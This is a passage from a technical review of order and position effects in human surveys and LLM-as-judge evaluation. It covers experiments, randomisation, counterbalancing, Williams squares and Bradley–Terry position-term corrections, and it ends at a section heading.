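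A third option can also take support from whichever option it resembles. Suppose A and B each win half the time, and the evaluator adds a near-copy of B. Under independence, the copy takes support equally from A and B, so each of the three wins a third of the time. If the copy takes support only from B, A still wins half the time while B and its copy each win a quarter, so A looks twice as good as B.

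*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found a small effect in this direction when JEV chose labels for short texts. Adding a label similar to a wrong answer raised the log-odds of the right answer against that wrong answer by 0.099, enough to turn an even chance into about 52.5%. Unrelated labels shifted the log-odds by only 0.03 to 0.05.

In a related test on AI outputs, Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank three replies to the same prompt, then swapped one reply for another and had the models rank them again. When the swapped reply was last in the list, the ranking of the other two reversed in 10.5% of cases for the smaller model and 7.1% for the larger one. When it was first, the figures were 17.0% and 13.5%. The swapped reply was not chosen to be inferior, so the test does not measure a decoy effect, and some reversals may be random variation.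 The larger effect when the swapped reply came first would fit causal attention, since the model can draw on that reply as it reads the other two.

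## Whether models show the same order effects as people

To apply the survey findings to model judges, evaluators need to know how closely order effects in models match those in people. Models might shift on the same questions as people, in the same direction and by a similar amount, or they might respond to order differently. If they respond differently, the survey research is still a reason to check for order effects, but evaluators cannot use it to predict how changing the order will affect a particular judge.

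### Models that answer questionnaires

Much of the evidence comes from researchers giving models questionnaires, often to see whether models could replace some human respondents. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) took questions from Pew's American Trends Panel and changed them in five ways known to shift people's answers. They reversed the order of the options, turned a choice into a statement to agree with, used "forbid" wording, added a "don't know" option, or added a middle option. Nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families answered each version 50 times.

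To match people fully, a model's answers had to move in the same direction as people's answers are known to move for each of the five changes, on average across the questions. They also had to stay the same when the questions contained typos or words with scrambled letters, which people generally read without trouble. No model matched people on all five changes, and typos or scrambled letters significantly changed every model's answers. The largest Llama 2 base model came closest, but these errors still affected its answers to the questions used for three of the five changes.

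Models whose opinions resembled people's were not necessarily better at reproducing how those opinions shift. Survey researchers expect people with weak opinions to be easier to sway, but the models were unlikely to shift significantly when their original answers were uncertain. This may be partly because a shift is harder to detect statistically when 50 answers are already spread across several options.

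Tjuatja and colleagues took the human patterns from earlier studies that used different questions, so they could not check whether people and models shift on the same questions. They also did not compare the size of the shifts. Their result for reversed options is hard to interpret because their published formula is positive when an option is chosen more often in last place, but they describe the human pattern as a preference for the first option.

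Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, show the direction of the effect more clearly. They asked nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey in 12 versions, 25 times each. One version reversed the list of answers but kept each answer's number, so "1 = Very important" moved from the top of the list to the bottom. A preference for the number 1 therefore could not explain a change in the models' answers.

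The models received the questions as text, so Rupprecht and colleagues expected primacy, as in people who read a list. All nine models instead showed recency. They chose the originally first answer more often when it came last, with increases ranging from 5% to more than 2,000%. The largest increase was possible only because Llama-3.1-8B had rarely chosen the first answer in the original order. Each version produced at most 1,550 answers per model, so a 21-fold increase means that Llama originally chose the first answer less than 5% of the time.

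The later published version covered 18 models and 334,800 simulated interviews of one question each. According to Kang, it found recency effects in almost all the models.

Rupprecht and colleagues compare this recency effect to the one seen when people hear the options, but the cause is probably different, because a model has the whole list available when it answers. In Gallup's telephone experiments, an option gained about 2 percentage points on average from coming last, while four of the nine models chose the same answer about twice as often or more when it came last. The models' lists were longer than Gallup's pairs, which may explain some of this difference.

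The other changes had mixed results. Adding a middle option drew the larger models' answers towards the centre, as it does with people. People also tend to move to the middle when "Don't know" is removed, but no model did so consistently. Two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-6B, refused more often on most topics when told that the research was very important and that they had better not refuse to answer.

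Models can also favour a particular label, which makes them harder to compare with people. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024) gave 43 models questions from a US Census Bureau survey. The order and labels of the answer options largely determined the models' responses. For example, models preferred the option labelled "A".

None of these studies had people answer the same questions in both orders. Reiter and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, allows a closer comparison because people and models labelled the same tweets. On average, question order shifted people's and models' hate-speech labels in opposite directions.

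### Asking a model two questions in a row

In July 2026, Kang tested whether a model satisfies the QQ equality, the finding that people's answers to two questions disagree equally often whichever question comes first. The test measures the relationship between two answers, so it can detect more than a lean towards one option.

The first answer can influence the second only if it is in the conversation when the model receives the second question. Kang therefore asks the first question and records the probability the model gives to each of the two permitted answers. Kang then adds one of these answers to the conversation, as if the model had chosen it, asks the second question, and records the probabilities again. Kang does the same with the other answer in a separate copy of the conversation.

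Suppose the model has an 80% chance of saying yes to the first question. Its chance of saying yes to the second is 90% if its first answer is yes and 30% if its first answer is no. The two answers disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 14%. The equality predicts the same probability when the questions are asked in the other order.

Kang used 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from classic surveys, and five were new. The other three replaced the names in classic pairs, for example using Tony Blair and Gordon Brown instead of Clinton and Gore, to check whether the model's answers depended on memorization of the original surveys. Kang counted the equality as satisfied if the chance of disagreement differed by no more than 2 percentage points between the orders. It held for five of the 18 pairs.

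These counts are weak evidence about how the model answers, because the model was nearly certain of most answers. In 17 of the 18 pairs, one answer had a probability above 99% in more than half of the measurements. When every answer is nearly certain, the chance of disagreement in each order is close to 0% or 100%. The equality then holds almost perfectly if the model's answers stay the same, and fails by almost 100 percentage points if one of them flips. In a survey of people, a few respondents changing their answers can shift the total by only a few points.

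Kang suggests that the model may have been this certain because training to follow instructions encouraged it to commit to one answer, or because it had strong preferences on these particular questions. Counting only the two permitted answers did not cause the certainty, since the model gave almost no probability to any other word.

Surveys also combine answers from many people, so half of a sample may call Clinton honest even if each respondent is quite sure of their answer. A single model with a fixed prompt is more like one respondent than a whole sample. Kang asked the model to answer as an average American adult would have in the year of the original survey. Its answers remained nearly deterministic for seven of the eight pairs tested this way, although some answers reversed. For one pair from 1979, the difference in disagreement between the two orders rose from about 1 point to 100.

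The results also changed when Kang swapped the letters, A and B, that stood for the two answers. For the questions about Clinton and Gore, the difference in disagreement between the two orders was −56 points with one labelling and +92 with the other. In Gallup's survey, the difference was less than half a point. In four of the 13 pairs with letter labels, the equality held with one labelling and failed with the other.

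The model's order effects were also much larger than people's. Averaged over both labellings, the model's share of "yes" answers changed by 28 points for one of the Clinton and Gore questions and 46 points for the other when that question came second. In people, the changes were 7 and 8 points.

Even if the model had always satisfied the equality, that would not have shown that it answers as people do. As explained earlier, a model that sometimes repeats its first answer and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first would also satisfy it. For one pair of questions in Kang's test, the equality held despite a large order effect. In one order, the model said yes to both questions with probability 39% and no to both with probability 61%. In the other, it always said no to both. The equality held because the two answers never disagreed in either order.

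Repetition can also break the equality, if a model repeats "no" more readily than "yes". Let r_n and r_y be the chances of repeating each answer, and let a and b be the chances of saying yes to questions A and B when each comes first. The chance of disagreement when A comes first, minus the chance when B comes first, is

(r_n − r_y)(a − b)

If the model repeats "no" 60% of the time and "yes" 20%, and a and b are 80% and 30%, the difference is 20 points. The test result therefore does not identify the cause of an order effect. Kang also tested only one small model, Qwen3-4B, so the near-certain answers and the large effects of labels may not be typical of other models.

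### People and simulated users ranking chatbots

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared people and a model on a task much closer to judging AI outputs. The 530 participants, from 52 countries, each talked to four chatbots in side-by-side panels and then ranked the four conversations. They did this for four kinds of topic, with the chatbots in random positions.

GPT-4o then simulated each participant, using their demographic details and their descriptions of their values and what they wanted from AI. In one version, the simulated users ranked the real participants' conversations. In the other, they ranked conversations they had held with the chatbots themselves. The table shows how often the conversation in the first or last position ranked best. Without position bias, each figure would be about 25%.

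| Who ranked the conversations | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| Simulated users, people's conversations | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| Simulated users, their own conversations | 44.9% | 7.2% |

People mildly preferred the panel on the far right, while simulated users strongly favoured the first position. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people's preference comes from how readers of left-to-right languages divide their attention across a screen, and that the simulated users' preference comes from the model processing the conversations in sequence. The experiment cannot separate these explanations from an effect of the format, because people saw the panels together and could move between them.

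The gap between first and last position was twice as large when the simulated users held their own conversations, even though the same model did the ranking. One measurement of a model's position bias may therefore poorly predict its bias on slightly different material.

People and simulated users both favoured longer, more specific and more flattering replies, to a similar degree. An extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of a conversation ranking best by about 1.15, with no clear difference between the two groups. A model judge can therefore share some of people's preferences about content without sharing their response to position.

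Despite the strong position bias, the simulated users' rankings gave nearly the same overall result as people's. Estimates of the four chatbots' strength correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with those from people, although high correlations are easier to get with only four chatbots. The simulated users who ranked people's conversations swapped the top two chatbots, which were nearly tied in people's rankings. The overall results matched closely partly because positions were random, so each chatbot benefited from coming first about equally often.

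Showing the chatbots in a fixed order could have given a very different result. When people chose among the chatbots' opening replies, the most popular chatbot won 31.8% of the time and the least popular 17.7%, a gap of 14 points. When the simulated users ranked their own conversations, the gap between first and last position was almost 38 points, so position could easily have outweighed a 14-point difference between chatbots.

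Randomizing positions did not make simulated users' individual judgments reliable. They picked the same favourite as the real participant in 40.1% of trials when they ranked that person's conversations, and in 32.3% when they ranked conversations they had held themselves. Chance would give 25%. People's own rankings and numerical ratings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time.

GPT-4o is an old model, and many newer judges have weaker position biases on standard benchmarks. The 44.9% figure is best read as an example of how far a model can differ from people.

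### Which survey findings apply to models

Order effects in people can predict which questions will shift for models only if people and models respond for similar reasons. The main explanations of these effects in people, such as evenhandedness, subtraction and satisficing, are all based on human habits. Models may not share any of these habits, and the experiments so far give little reason to assume they do.

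Models learn from human writing, so they could have picked up some of the same habits. The larger models' tendency to choose a middle option and GPT-4o's preference for longer replies both resemble human behaviour. But researchers would need to demonstrate each shared effect separately for each model and type of question. Until then, an evaluator cannot assume that order will not affect a model judge's answer to a question just because it did not affect people's answers. Survey researchers would also be unwise to rely on a model to find the order effects in a questionnaire meant for people.

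The size of a human order effect does not carry over to models either. The average lean of 2 points in telephone surveys cannot be used to correct a model's results, because the model may lean by 20 points or in the opposite direction.

Randomizing or balancing the order of outputs works for models as well as for people, because neither method depends on this psychology. Suppose an output would win 55% of comparisons without position bias, and a judge's bias raises that by 10 percentage points when the output comes first and lowers it by 10 when it comes second. The output then wins 65% of the time in first place and 45% in second, which averages to 55%. If the judge had the opposite bias, the two figures would swap and the average would be the same.

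Survey methods for calculating uncertainty need more care when applied to models, because asking one model the same question 1,000 times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than surveying 1,000 people. The repeats give a precise estimate of how that model answers that question, but an evaluator has to test more models and more outputs to find out whether an order effect is common among models or across outputs.

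## Study designs that balance or reduce order effects

Evaluators can address many order effects before collecting verdicts by planning what each judge sees and in which order. Some designs spread an effect evenly across systems so that none gains from it, while others try to prevent it. Most of these designs work for both human raters and model judges, but the details differ because raters remember earlier items, while a model given a fresh prompt has no access to them.

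### Random order and counterbalancing

The simplest design randomizes the order of each pair. If system X's outputs come first in about half of the pairs, position bias helps X about as often as it hurts it. *Counterbalancing* puts X first in exactly half of the pairs.

The difference between the two matters mainly in small studies. Suppose system X, like the output in the earlier example, wins 65% of comparisons when it is shown first and 45% when it is shown second. In a study of 100 pairs, a random draw could easily put X first 55 times, which raises its expected win rate from 55% to 56%. With 10,000 pairs, an equally likely imbalance would change the expected win rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

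Neither method removes the bias from any single verdict. A rater who always picks the first output will still do so, but the errors will no longer favour one system, which makes the totals fairer.

Many datasets have three votes per pair, so the two orders can't be used equally often for each pair. Suppose two outputs are equally good and each rater picks the first one 60% of the time. If two raters see X first and the third sees Y first, X wins the majority vote 55% of the time. If all three see X first, X wins 65% of the time. An even number of raters, half in each order, removes this advantage but allows tied votes.

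Raters may remember a pair they have already seen, so different raters have to judge its two orders. It also helps if each rater sees each system first about equally often. Otherwise, a few raters with a strong preference for one position could still skew the results toward one system.

Survey researchers can also randomise the order of whole questions. Schwarz and Hippler (1992), in *Buffer items*, list this as one of four ways to deal with question order, along with ignoring the problem, running a split-ballot experiment and separating related questions. They note that few researchers randomised and that doing so can disrupt the flow of an interview. A series of AI output pairs usually has no such flow, so evaluators have little reason to avoid randomising the order of the pairs.

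Even when items appear in random order, an average can be a poor measure of quality. Li and Ding simulated a judge that accepted or rejected 30 items in random order. The items formed two groups of 15 with the same average quality, but quality varied much more in group A. Group A had the higher average acceptance rate in 83% of simulations with 30 batches and 98% with 150, whereas an unbiased method would favour it half the time.

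Two groups of items can have the same average quality but different acceptance rates, because acceptance rates do not rise in a straight line with quality. Li and Ding measure quality in log-odds. Items with log-odds of 2 and −3 have acceptance rates of 88% and 5%, which average 46%. Two items at −0.5 have the same average log-odds, but each has an acceptance rate of only 38%. This difference would occur even without order effects. Comparing the groups by acceptance rate is a mistake only if the evaluator wants to compare average quality on the log-odds scale, not if they want to know which group the judge accepts more often.

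### When the two orders disagree

A model judge can compare every pair in both orders, which takes two calls per pair instead of one. This balances order within each pair. If the winner changes with the order, the evaluator needs a rule for handling the pair, such as averaging the two verdicts, calling it a tie, or discarding it.

Averaging gives each output half a win, and so does calling the pair a tie if the scoring counts a tie as half a win. The two rules then produce the same win rate, but discarding the pair can produce a very different one.

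To see why, suppose X's quality score is q points higher than Y's in the Bradley–Terry model, and coming first adds b to an output's log-odds of winning. X's log-odds are then q + b in first place and q − b in second. If the two verdicts are independent, the odds that X wins both rather than losing both are

e^(q+b) × e^(q−b) = e^(2q)

Discarding flips therefore cancels the position bias but doubles the apparent difference in quality. If q is 1, X should win 73% of comparisons:

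| Advantage of coming first (b) | X wins when first | X wins when second | Average of both orders | X's win rate after discarding flips | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 88% | 61% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 88% | 50% |
| 3 | 98% | 12% | 55% | 88% | 13% |

Averaging the verdicts from both orders makes X's lead look smaller as position bias grows. Discarding pairs whose verdict flips makes the lead look too large even when the judge has no position bias, because X has to win or lose twice for a pair to count. Both rules put X ahead, so the choice between them matters less for picking the better system than for measuring its lead. An evaluator who discards flips should report how many pairs were dropped, since a win rate of 88% means much less if it comes from 13% of the pairs.

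The choice also affects reward models. If the training data contain one verdict for each output, or a tie that counts as half a win each, the reward model learns to give the two outputs similar scores. Similar scores are right if the outputs are equally good, but a judge can also reverse its verdict when the order changes on a pair with a clear winner, as in the experiment with planted flaws in research designs. Discarding such pairs avoids teaching the reward model that the outputs are equal, but removes many of the close comparisons that could teach it finer distinctions.

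Having a model judge the same pair more times can settle some cases in which its verdict flips with the order. Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, had three language models, which they do not name, judge pairs of search results and pairs of answers. Each model judged each pair up to 12 times in each order, and the majority of the 24 verdicts decided the winner.

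For 94% to 99% of pairs, at least one order produced the same verdict in all 12 runs. Suppose a judge always picks X when X comes first, and picks Y in 11 of 12 runs when Y comes first. X then wins 13 votes to 11, but the judge's preference for X shows up only in the one run where it picked X despite its bias toward the first answer.

This pattern makes it possible to stop early. Vardasbi and colleagues ran both orders once, stopped if the same output won twice, and otherwise repeated both orders until one output had more votes. Another version used the confidence that the judge stated in its verdicts to decide when to give up and declare a tie. The table shows the average number of calls per pair across the three models:

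| Method | Pairs of answers | Pairs of search results |
|---|---|---|
| Each order once | 2 | 2 |
| Repeat until one output leads | 3.3–9.4 | 3.1–4.8 |
| Use stated confidence to stop sooner | 2.6–4.7 | 2.4–2.9 |
| Each order 12 times | 24 | 24 |

Repeating until one output led was as accurate as using all 24 verdicts, and the confidence-based version was nearly as accurate. Running each order once was clearly less accurate, perhaps partly because it leaves a tie whenever swapping the order reverses the verdict.

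The results also show why it helps to treat each pair separately. On one set of answers, one model favoured the first position for 30% of pairs and the second for 33%, and was consistent on only 37%. The two biases nearly cancelled out on average, so subtracting the average bias from every verdict would have corrected almost nothing.

On a limited budget, it may be better to judge more pairs than to judge each pair in both orders. Suppose two systems are about equally good, the judge never calls a tie, and swapping the order reverses its choice on a share f of pairs. Judging n pairs in both orders gives a standard error of √((1 − f)/4n) for a system's win rate. Using the same number of calls to judge 2n different pairs, each in one random order, gives a standard error of √(1/8n). Using both orders is more precise only if f is above 50%.

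With 1,000 calls and a flip rate of 40%, the standard error is 1.7 points for 500 pairs judged in both orders and 1.6 points for 1,000 pairs judged in one order. If the benchmark has only 500 pairs, using both orders lowers the standard error from 2.2 points to 1.7. Judging in both orders is also better for labelling individual pairs, because you can't tell from a single verdict whether the order decided it.

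### Keeping the order fixed

Researchers who want to measure change over time often keep the order of questions fixed instead of randomising it. If a question always follows the same other questions, the order effect should shift the answers by about the same amount each year, so the difference between years will still be accurate. Each year's level will still be biased. For example, if an earlier question lowers reported trust in other people by 5 points every year, the survey can correctly show that trust has fallen, but it will underestimate trust in every year.

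The General Social Survey has tried to measure trends this way since 1972. Smith explains that its designers keep groups of related questions in the same internal order, put new questions at the end of a group or of the whole survey, and check sudden jumps in the results for order effects.

They could not keep the whole questionnaire the same, partly because until 1988 most questions appeared in only two of every three surveys. The questions before a given item therefore changed from year to year, and an order effect could look like a change in opinion. For example, people said others were more helpful when the question followed items about leisure than when it followed items about economic standing and violence. Alternating between these two orders would make belief in people's helpfulness seem to rise and fall.

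In 1988 the survey began using three versions of the questionnaire every year, each given to a random third of respondents. This design combines the benefits of fixed and random order, because researchers can compare each version with its counterpart in other years to measure change, and compare the versions within one year to find order effects.

Keeping questions in the same order does not make a measured trend reliable if the order effect itself changes. Between 1948 and 1980, the share of Americans who would admit Communist reporters rose from 37% to 57% when that question came first, but only from 73% to 76% when it followed the one about American reporters. A survey that kept to one order would have found either a large change in opinion or almost none, depending on the order.

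The same problem can affect a leaderboard that always shows the baseline's answer first. Suppose being shown second lowers a model's log-odds of winning by 0.5. A model that should win 50% of comparisons then wins 38%, and one that should win 95% wins 92%. The ranking is still correct, but the gap between the models grows from 45 points to 54. Replacing the judge could also change the position bias, which would make new scores not comparable with earlier ones. Judging both orders takes only twice as many judgments, so evaluators who use models as judges have less reason than pollsters to accept a fixed order.

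### Buffer questions and fresh prompts

Survey designers often put unrelated *buffer questions* between two questions that might affect each other. *Measurement*, a review of how ageing affects people's answers, explains that the buffer gives the earlier information time to fade from memory. By the same logic, question-order effects should be weaker in older people whose memory has declined, and the available data support this.

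But some order effects persist through long buffers of unrelated questions. Bishop and colleagues asked people how closely they followed public affairs, either before or after asking what their representative in Congress had done for their district, which most could not answer. Those asked afterwards reported following public affairs less closely. Putting 33, 40 or even 101 unrelated questions between the two, which took between 7 and 17 minutes, hardly weakened the effect.

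Schwarz and Hippler suggest that not knowing the answer was still the most relevant experience people could remember when they judged their own interest in politics. Questions about cable television gave them no reason to think differently about it. If so, a single question that offered another explanation for not knowing the answer could work better than a long buffer.

Schwarz and Schuman tested this with 597 Americans. When the question about public affairs came first, 21% said they followed them only now and then or hardly at all. This rose to 39.4% when that question came after the one about the representative's record. It was 29.6% in a third group, who also rated how well the representative kept the public informed before they answered the question about public affairs.

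The extra question therefore removed about half of the effect. Schwarz and Hippler note that 29.6% was not significantly higher than 21%, but if the three groups were the same size, the standard error of that 8.6-point gap is over 4 points, so a sizeable effect could easily have remained. *Question-Order Effects in Surveys* (2003) similarly reports that a question offering an excuse for poor political knowledge weakened the effect without clearly removing it.

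A buffer can also reverse an effect. In a 1989 study, American students said whether either a parent–teacher association or the Ku Klux Klan should have the right to speak freely in public, then answered the same question about citizens. With no buffer, support for citizens' free speech was lower after the question about the parent–teacher association than after the one about the Klan, a contrast effect. With eight questions in between, it was higher, an assimilation effect.

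The inclusion/exclusion model can explain both results. When the questions are next to each other, people leave out the group they have just judged. After a short buffer, they still have the group in mind but no longer see a reason to leave it out. A very long buffer may let them forget it. In an experiment on German students, asking about a far-right party lowered support for free speech when six questions came in between, but support was at its usual level when there were 31. With no buffer, there was a small contrast effect, which was not statistically significant.

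The evidence on whether buffers work in general is mixed. According to Smith, the experiments by Bishop and by Schuman, Kalton and Ludwig (1983) found that order effects weakened little or not at all, even with a large buffer. A later analysis by Tourangeau and colleagues combined several experiments and found that intervening questions weakened the effects. Smith suggests that the early studies may have chosen unusually strong effects, in which case buffers would work better for ordinary questions than those studies imply.

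Some order effects do not affect answers to later questions. *Context Effects in Attitude Surveys* describes experiments in two surveys about privacy. In each, four out of five changes in order affected answers to the questions involved, but none affected answers to later attitude questions.

Researchers can scatter related questions across the questionnaire instead of adding a buffer. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, describe a test with the Monetary Control Bill, which few people had heard of. Support for the bill was 27.5% right after a block of questions about inflation, 8.8% when the same questions were scattered earlier in the questionnaire, and 12.5% after unrelated questions. The percentages are all consistent with 80 people per group, in which case the last two differ by only three people.

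People had apparently used the block of questions to guess that the bill would reduce inflation. For another unfamiliar issue, explaining it in the question removed the block's effect without moving any questions. Clearly defining "better" may likewise give raters less reason to infer its meaning from earlier items.

This evidence suggests that putting a few unrelated pairs between similar ones may help raters but is not reliable. A rater who has just found an invented source in one reply may stay suspicious for much longer than one who has read a dull reply.

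For model judges, using a fresh prompt for each pair is better than using a buffer, because it prevents carryover without requiring the evaluator to guess how long the buffer should be. This works only if the system does not add earlier scores or stored notes to the prompt. A fresh prompt does not affect position bias within the pair.

### Showing items together

A survey can also show two related questions on the same screen, so that people see both before they answer either. Jones (2024), in *How does question order impact survey responses?*, tested this for the polling company YouGov by asking 2,000 American adults to rate the Democratic and Republican parties on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. Half saw both parties on one screen and half saw them on separate screens, with the order randomised in each half.

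When the two ratings were on separate screens, people who supported a party rated it about half a point lower on average if they had rated the other party first. They usually rated the other party negatively, and Jones suggests that they then moderated their view of their own party, much as people had in the experiment with American and Communist reporters. Order did not significantly change ratings of the other party. When both ratings were on one screen, order made no significant difference to either.

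A significant effect on separate screens but not on one screen is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two effects. Still, the effect on separate screens was clear. Jones randomly resampled the data 10,000 times, and in every sample, people rated their own party higher when it came first. In an analysis that YouGov had not planned, the effect was stronger among people who only leaned towards a party than among its firmer supporters.

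Two questions can still influence each other when they are shown together. People may compare the parties and adjust both ratings, whichever party is at the top. The two orders then give matching results, but these may differ from what people would say about one party alone.

A shared screen may also reduce data quality. An earlier YouGov experiment had found that separate screens generally produced better data, which is why Jones looked for a case where a shared screen might work better. In the experiment on labelling tweets, models trained on labels from the one-screen layout were the least accurate at detecting offensive language. A shared screen is therefore most useful when a strong order effect is likely.

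Raters who compare two outputs usually see them together, so the YouGov result is more relevant when they score replies one at a time. Showing both replies before asking for either score might make the scores depend less on order. Raters may still favour a position on the screen, though. The people who ranked four chatbots in side-by-side panels mildly favoured the panel on the far right.

Causal attention makes a model judge process two answers differently even when they are in the same prompt, unless the evaluator uses a method such as PINE.

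### Repeating a choice with the sides swapped

In a *conjoint survey*, people repeatedly choose between two profiles, such as political candidates whose age, experience and policies vary at random. The task resembles comparing AI outputs, and researchers face the same problem of separating preferences from careless or random answers.

Clayton and colleagues measure this unreliability by repeating an earlier choice later in the survey, with the left and right profiles swapped. The share of people who choose the same profile both times shows how reliable the answers are. If each answer has an independent chance e of being an error, the two answers agree with probability

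(1 − e)² + e²

Agreement of 80% therefore implies an error rate of about 11%, because an error in either answer, but not in both, produces a disagreement.

Swapping the sides when a pair of profiles is repeated keeps people who always click one side from inflating measured reliability. Suppose 10% of people always click the left profile and everyone else has firm preferences. If the profiles stay in the same places, everyone chooses the same profile twice and agreement is 100%. Swapping them lowers agreement to 90%, because the people who always click left choose a different profile the second time.

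A swapped repeat alone cannot separate position bias from random error, just as a swap test on a model judge cannot. Evaluators could swap the sides for a random half of the repeats and keep them the same for the rest. Random error lowers agreement in both halves, while position bias makes agreement differ between them. In the example with people who always click left, the difference is 10 points.

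This design would suit studies of raters because it needs only one or two extra comparisons per person. The repeated pair should come long after the original, so that raters are less likely to recognise it. Distinctive AI outputs may be easier to recognise than profiles made from the same few characteristics. The repeat provides an error rate for a statistical correction, but does not itself remove bias from the original verdicts.

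### Williams squares

When each judge works through several items, the evaluator may want to balance both the place of each item and what comes just before it. A *Williams square* does this with few orders. For four items, it could look like this:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Order 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Order 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Order 4 | D | A | C | B |

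Each item appears once in each position and immediately follows every other item exactly once. For example, C follows D in the first order, B in the second and A in the fourth, and comes first in the third.

Simple rotation also puts each item in every position once, but it doesn't balance which item follows which. In the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, B comes right after A three times. If A is unusually good and makes the next item look worse, this will hurt B more than C or D. The Williams square spreads the effect equally over the other items and needs only four of the 24 possible orders.

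One square is enough for any even number of items, while an odd number usually requires two. A study with raters could give each order in the square to a different person, so six outputs would need six raters or a multiple of six. With model judges, each order is a separate prompt. Li and Ding also randomly reassign the items to the letters for each new square, so the evaluator does not keep using the same few sequences.

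To see how much the square helps, Li and Ding simulated judges that accepted or rejected six items, one of which was slightly better than the rest. They based the judges on their models of Claude Haiku 4.5, which strongly favours the first item in a batch, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which treats every place about equally. The table shows how often the best item had the highest acceptance rate:

| Simulated judge | Batches | Random orders | Williams square | Gain (points) |
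|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 46.7% | 47.9% | 1.2 |
| | 12 | 48.0% | 49.9% | 2.0 |
| | 18 | 48.1% | 51.2% | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 44.6% | 44.1% | −0.5 |
| | 12 | 47.8% | 47.7% | −0.1 |
| | 18 | 49.8% | 49.3% | −0.5 |

The standard error of each gain is about 0.7 points, so the two larger gains for Claude are clear, while the smallest could be chance. None of Gemini's results differs clearly from zero. Accuracy rises little with more batches because Li and Ding reduced the best item's advantage each time to keep the task about equally hard.

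The square helps with Claude because random orders can be uneven in a small study. Over six randomly shuffled batches, an item has a 33% chance of never coming first and a 26% chance of coming first at least twice. Claude accepts items far more often when they come first, so an item that comes first twice can beat a better one that never comes first.

The benefit shrinks with longer lists because first place is a smaller part of each item's average. It also disappeared when Li and Ding estimated quality with a statistical model that accounted for position and earlier verdicts.

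The square balances only which item comes immediately before each other item. In the example, A comes two places before B and D but never two places before C, which could matter for judges influenced by verdicts before the most recent one. In another simulation, of a judge influenced by its last three verdicts, Li and Ding still found a modest gain.

All of these simulations used accept-or-reject verdicts on single items. An evaluator could treat each pair as one item in the square to balance carryover between comparisons, but would also have to counterbalance which output comes first within each pair.

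### The designs compared

| Design | What it balances or removes | What remains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | Average advantage of any position | Bias in single verdicts, chance imbalance in small studies | Strong, because it follows from random assignment |
| Counterbalancing between raters | The same advantage, with exactly equal numbers in each order | Bias in single verdicts | Strong, for the same reason |
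| Both orders with a model judge | Unequal positions within each pair | Flips, which need a rule | Strong for balance. One study of three models supports repeating calls to settle flips |
| Fixed order | False changes caused by moving questions | Bias in the level, and in the trend if the effect changes | Good when the effect is stable, but the reporter question is a clear exception |
| Buffer questions | Some carryover | Strong impressions, possible reversal of the effect | Mixed |
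| Fresh prompt for a model judge | Carryover from earlier items | Position bias within the pair | Strong, because the earlier items are absent |
| Showing items together | Some effects of question order in people | Influence of the items on each other, left–right bias | One clear experiment on political parties, mixed results for labelling tweets |
| Swapped repeat | Nothing, but it measures unreliability | Bias in the original verdicts | Sound in principle, but memory can inflate agreement |
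| Williams square | Unequal places and immediate predecessors | Some older carryover, bias in single verdicts | Gains of up to about 3 points in one simulated setting and none in another |

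## Estimating the order effect and correcting for it

Balancing the order stops position bias from favouring one system, but the bias still affects individual verdicts and makes differences in quality look smaller than they are. An evaluator who records which output came first can also estimate the bias and remove it from the scores.

### The position term

The Bradley–Terry model predicts a verdict from the quality scores of two outputs, whichever comes first. To account for order, statisticians add one number, the *position term* k:

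log-odds that the first output wins = first output's quality − second output's quality + k

A positive k favours the first output and a negative k favours the second. If two outputs are equally good, a k of 0.8 gives the first one a 69% chance of winning.

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, trace the order-effect term, k, to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver. The term is useful in taste tests, where people may prefer the sample they try first, and in sport, where it represents home advantage. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes BradleyTerry2, a software package that fits models with this term.

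The table shows how often the better of two outputs wins, for a small gap in quality with a moderate bias and for a large gap with a strong bias:

| | Gap 0.4, k = 0.8 | Gap 2, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better output comes first | 76.9% | 98.2% |
| Better output comes second | 40.1% | 50.0% |
| Average of the two orders | 58.5% | 74.1% |
| No position bias | 59.9% | 88.1% |

Averaging the two win rates barely shrinks the better output's lead in the first case but shrinks it a lot in the second. Averaging the log-odds instead avoids this. In the first case, the better output's log-odds are 1.2 when it comes first and −0.4 when it comes second. Their average, 0.4, is the true gap, and half their difference, 0.8, is k. In the second case, the log-odds are 4 and 0, so the gap and k are both 2. Cai and colleagues prove that this method always recovers the gap and k if the model is right, and that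 averaging win rates always shrinks the gap but never changes which output is ahead.

An evaluator can't do this calculation for a pair with only one verdict in each order, because each win rate is then 0% or 100%, and the log-odds are infinite. Instead, the software finds the quality scores and the single k that make the full set of verdicts most probable.

A position term also corrects the estimate when one output comes first more often than the other. If the better output in the first case comes first in 80% of comparisons, it wins 69.5% of them. Without a position term, that looks like a gap of 0.82, about twice the true gap of 0.4. With enough data, a model that includes the term recovers the true gap.

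The fit can still fail if the outputs divide into two groups and one group wins every comparison with the other, because no finite gap between the groups' scores is then large enough. To prevent this, researchers often add a small penalty that pulls extreme scores towards zero.

### Biased judges can look unreliable

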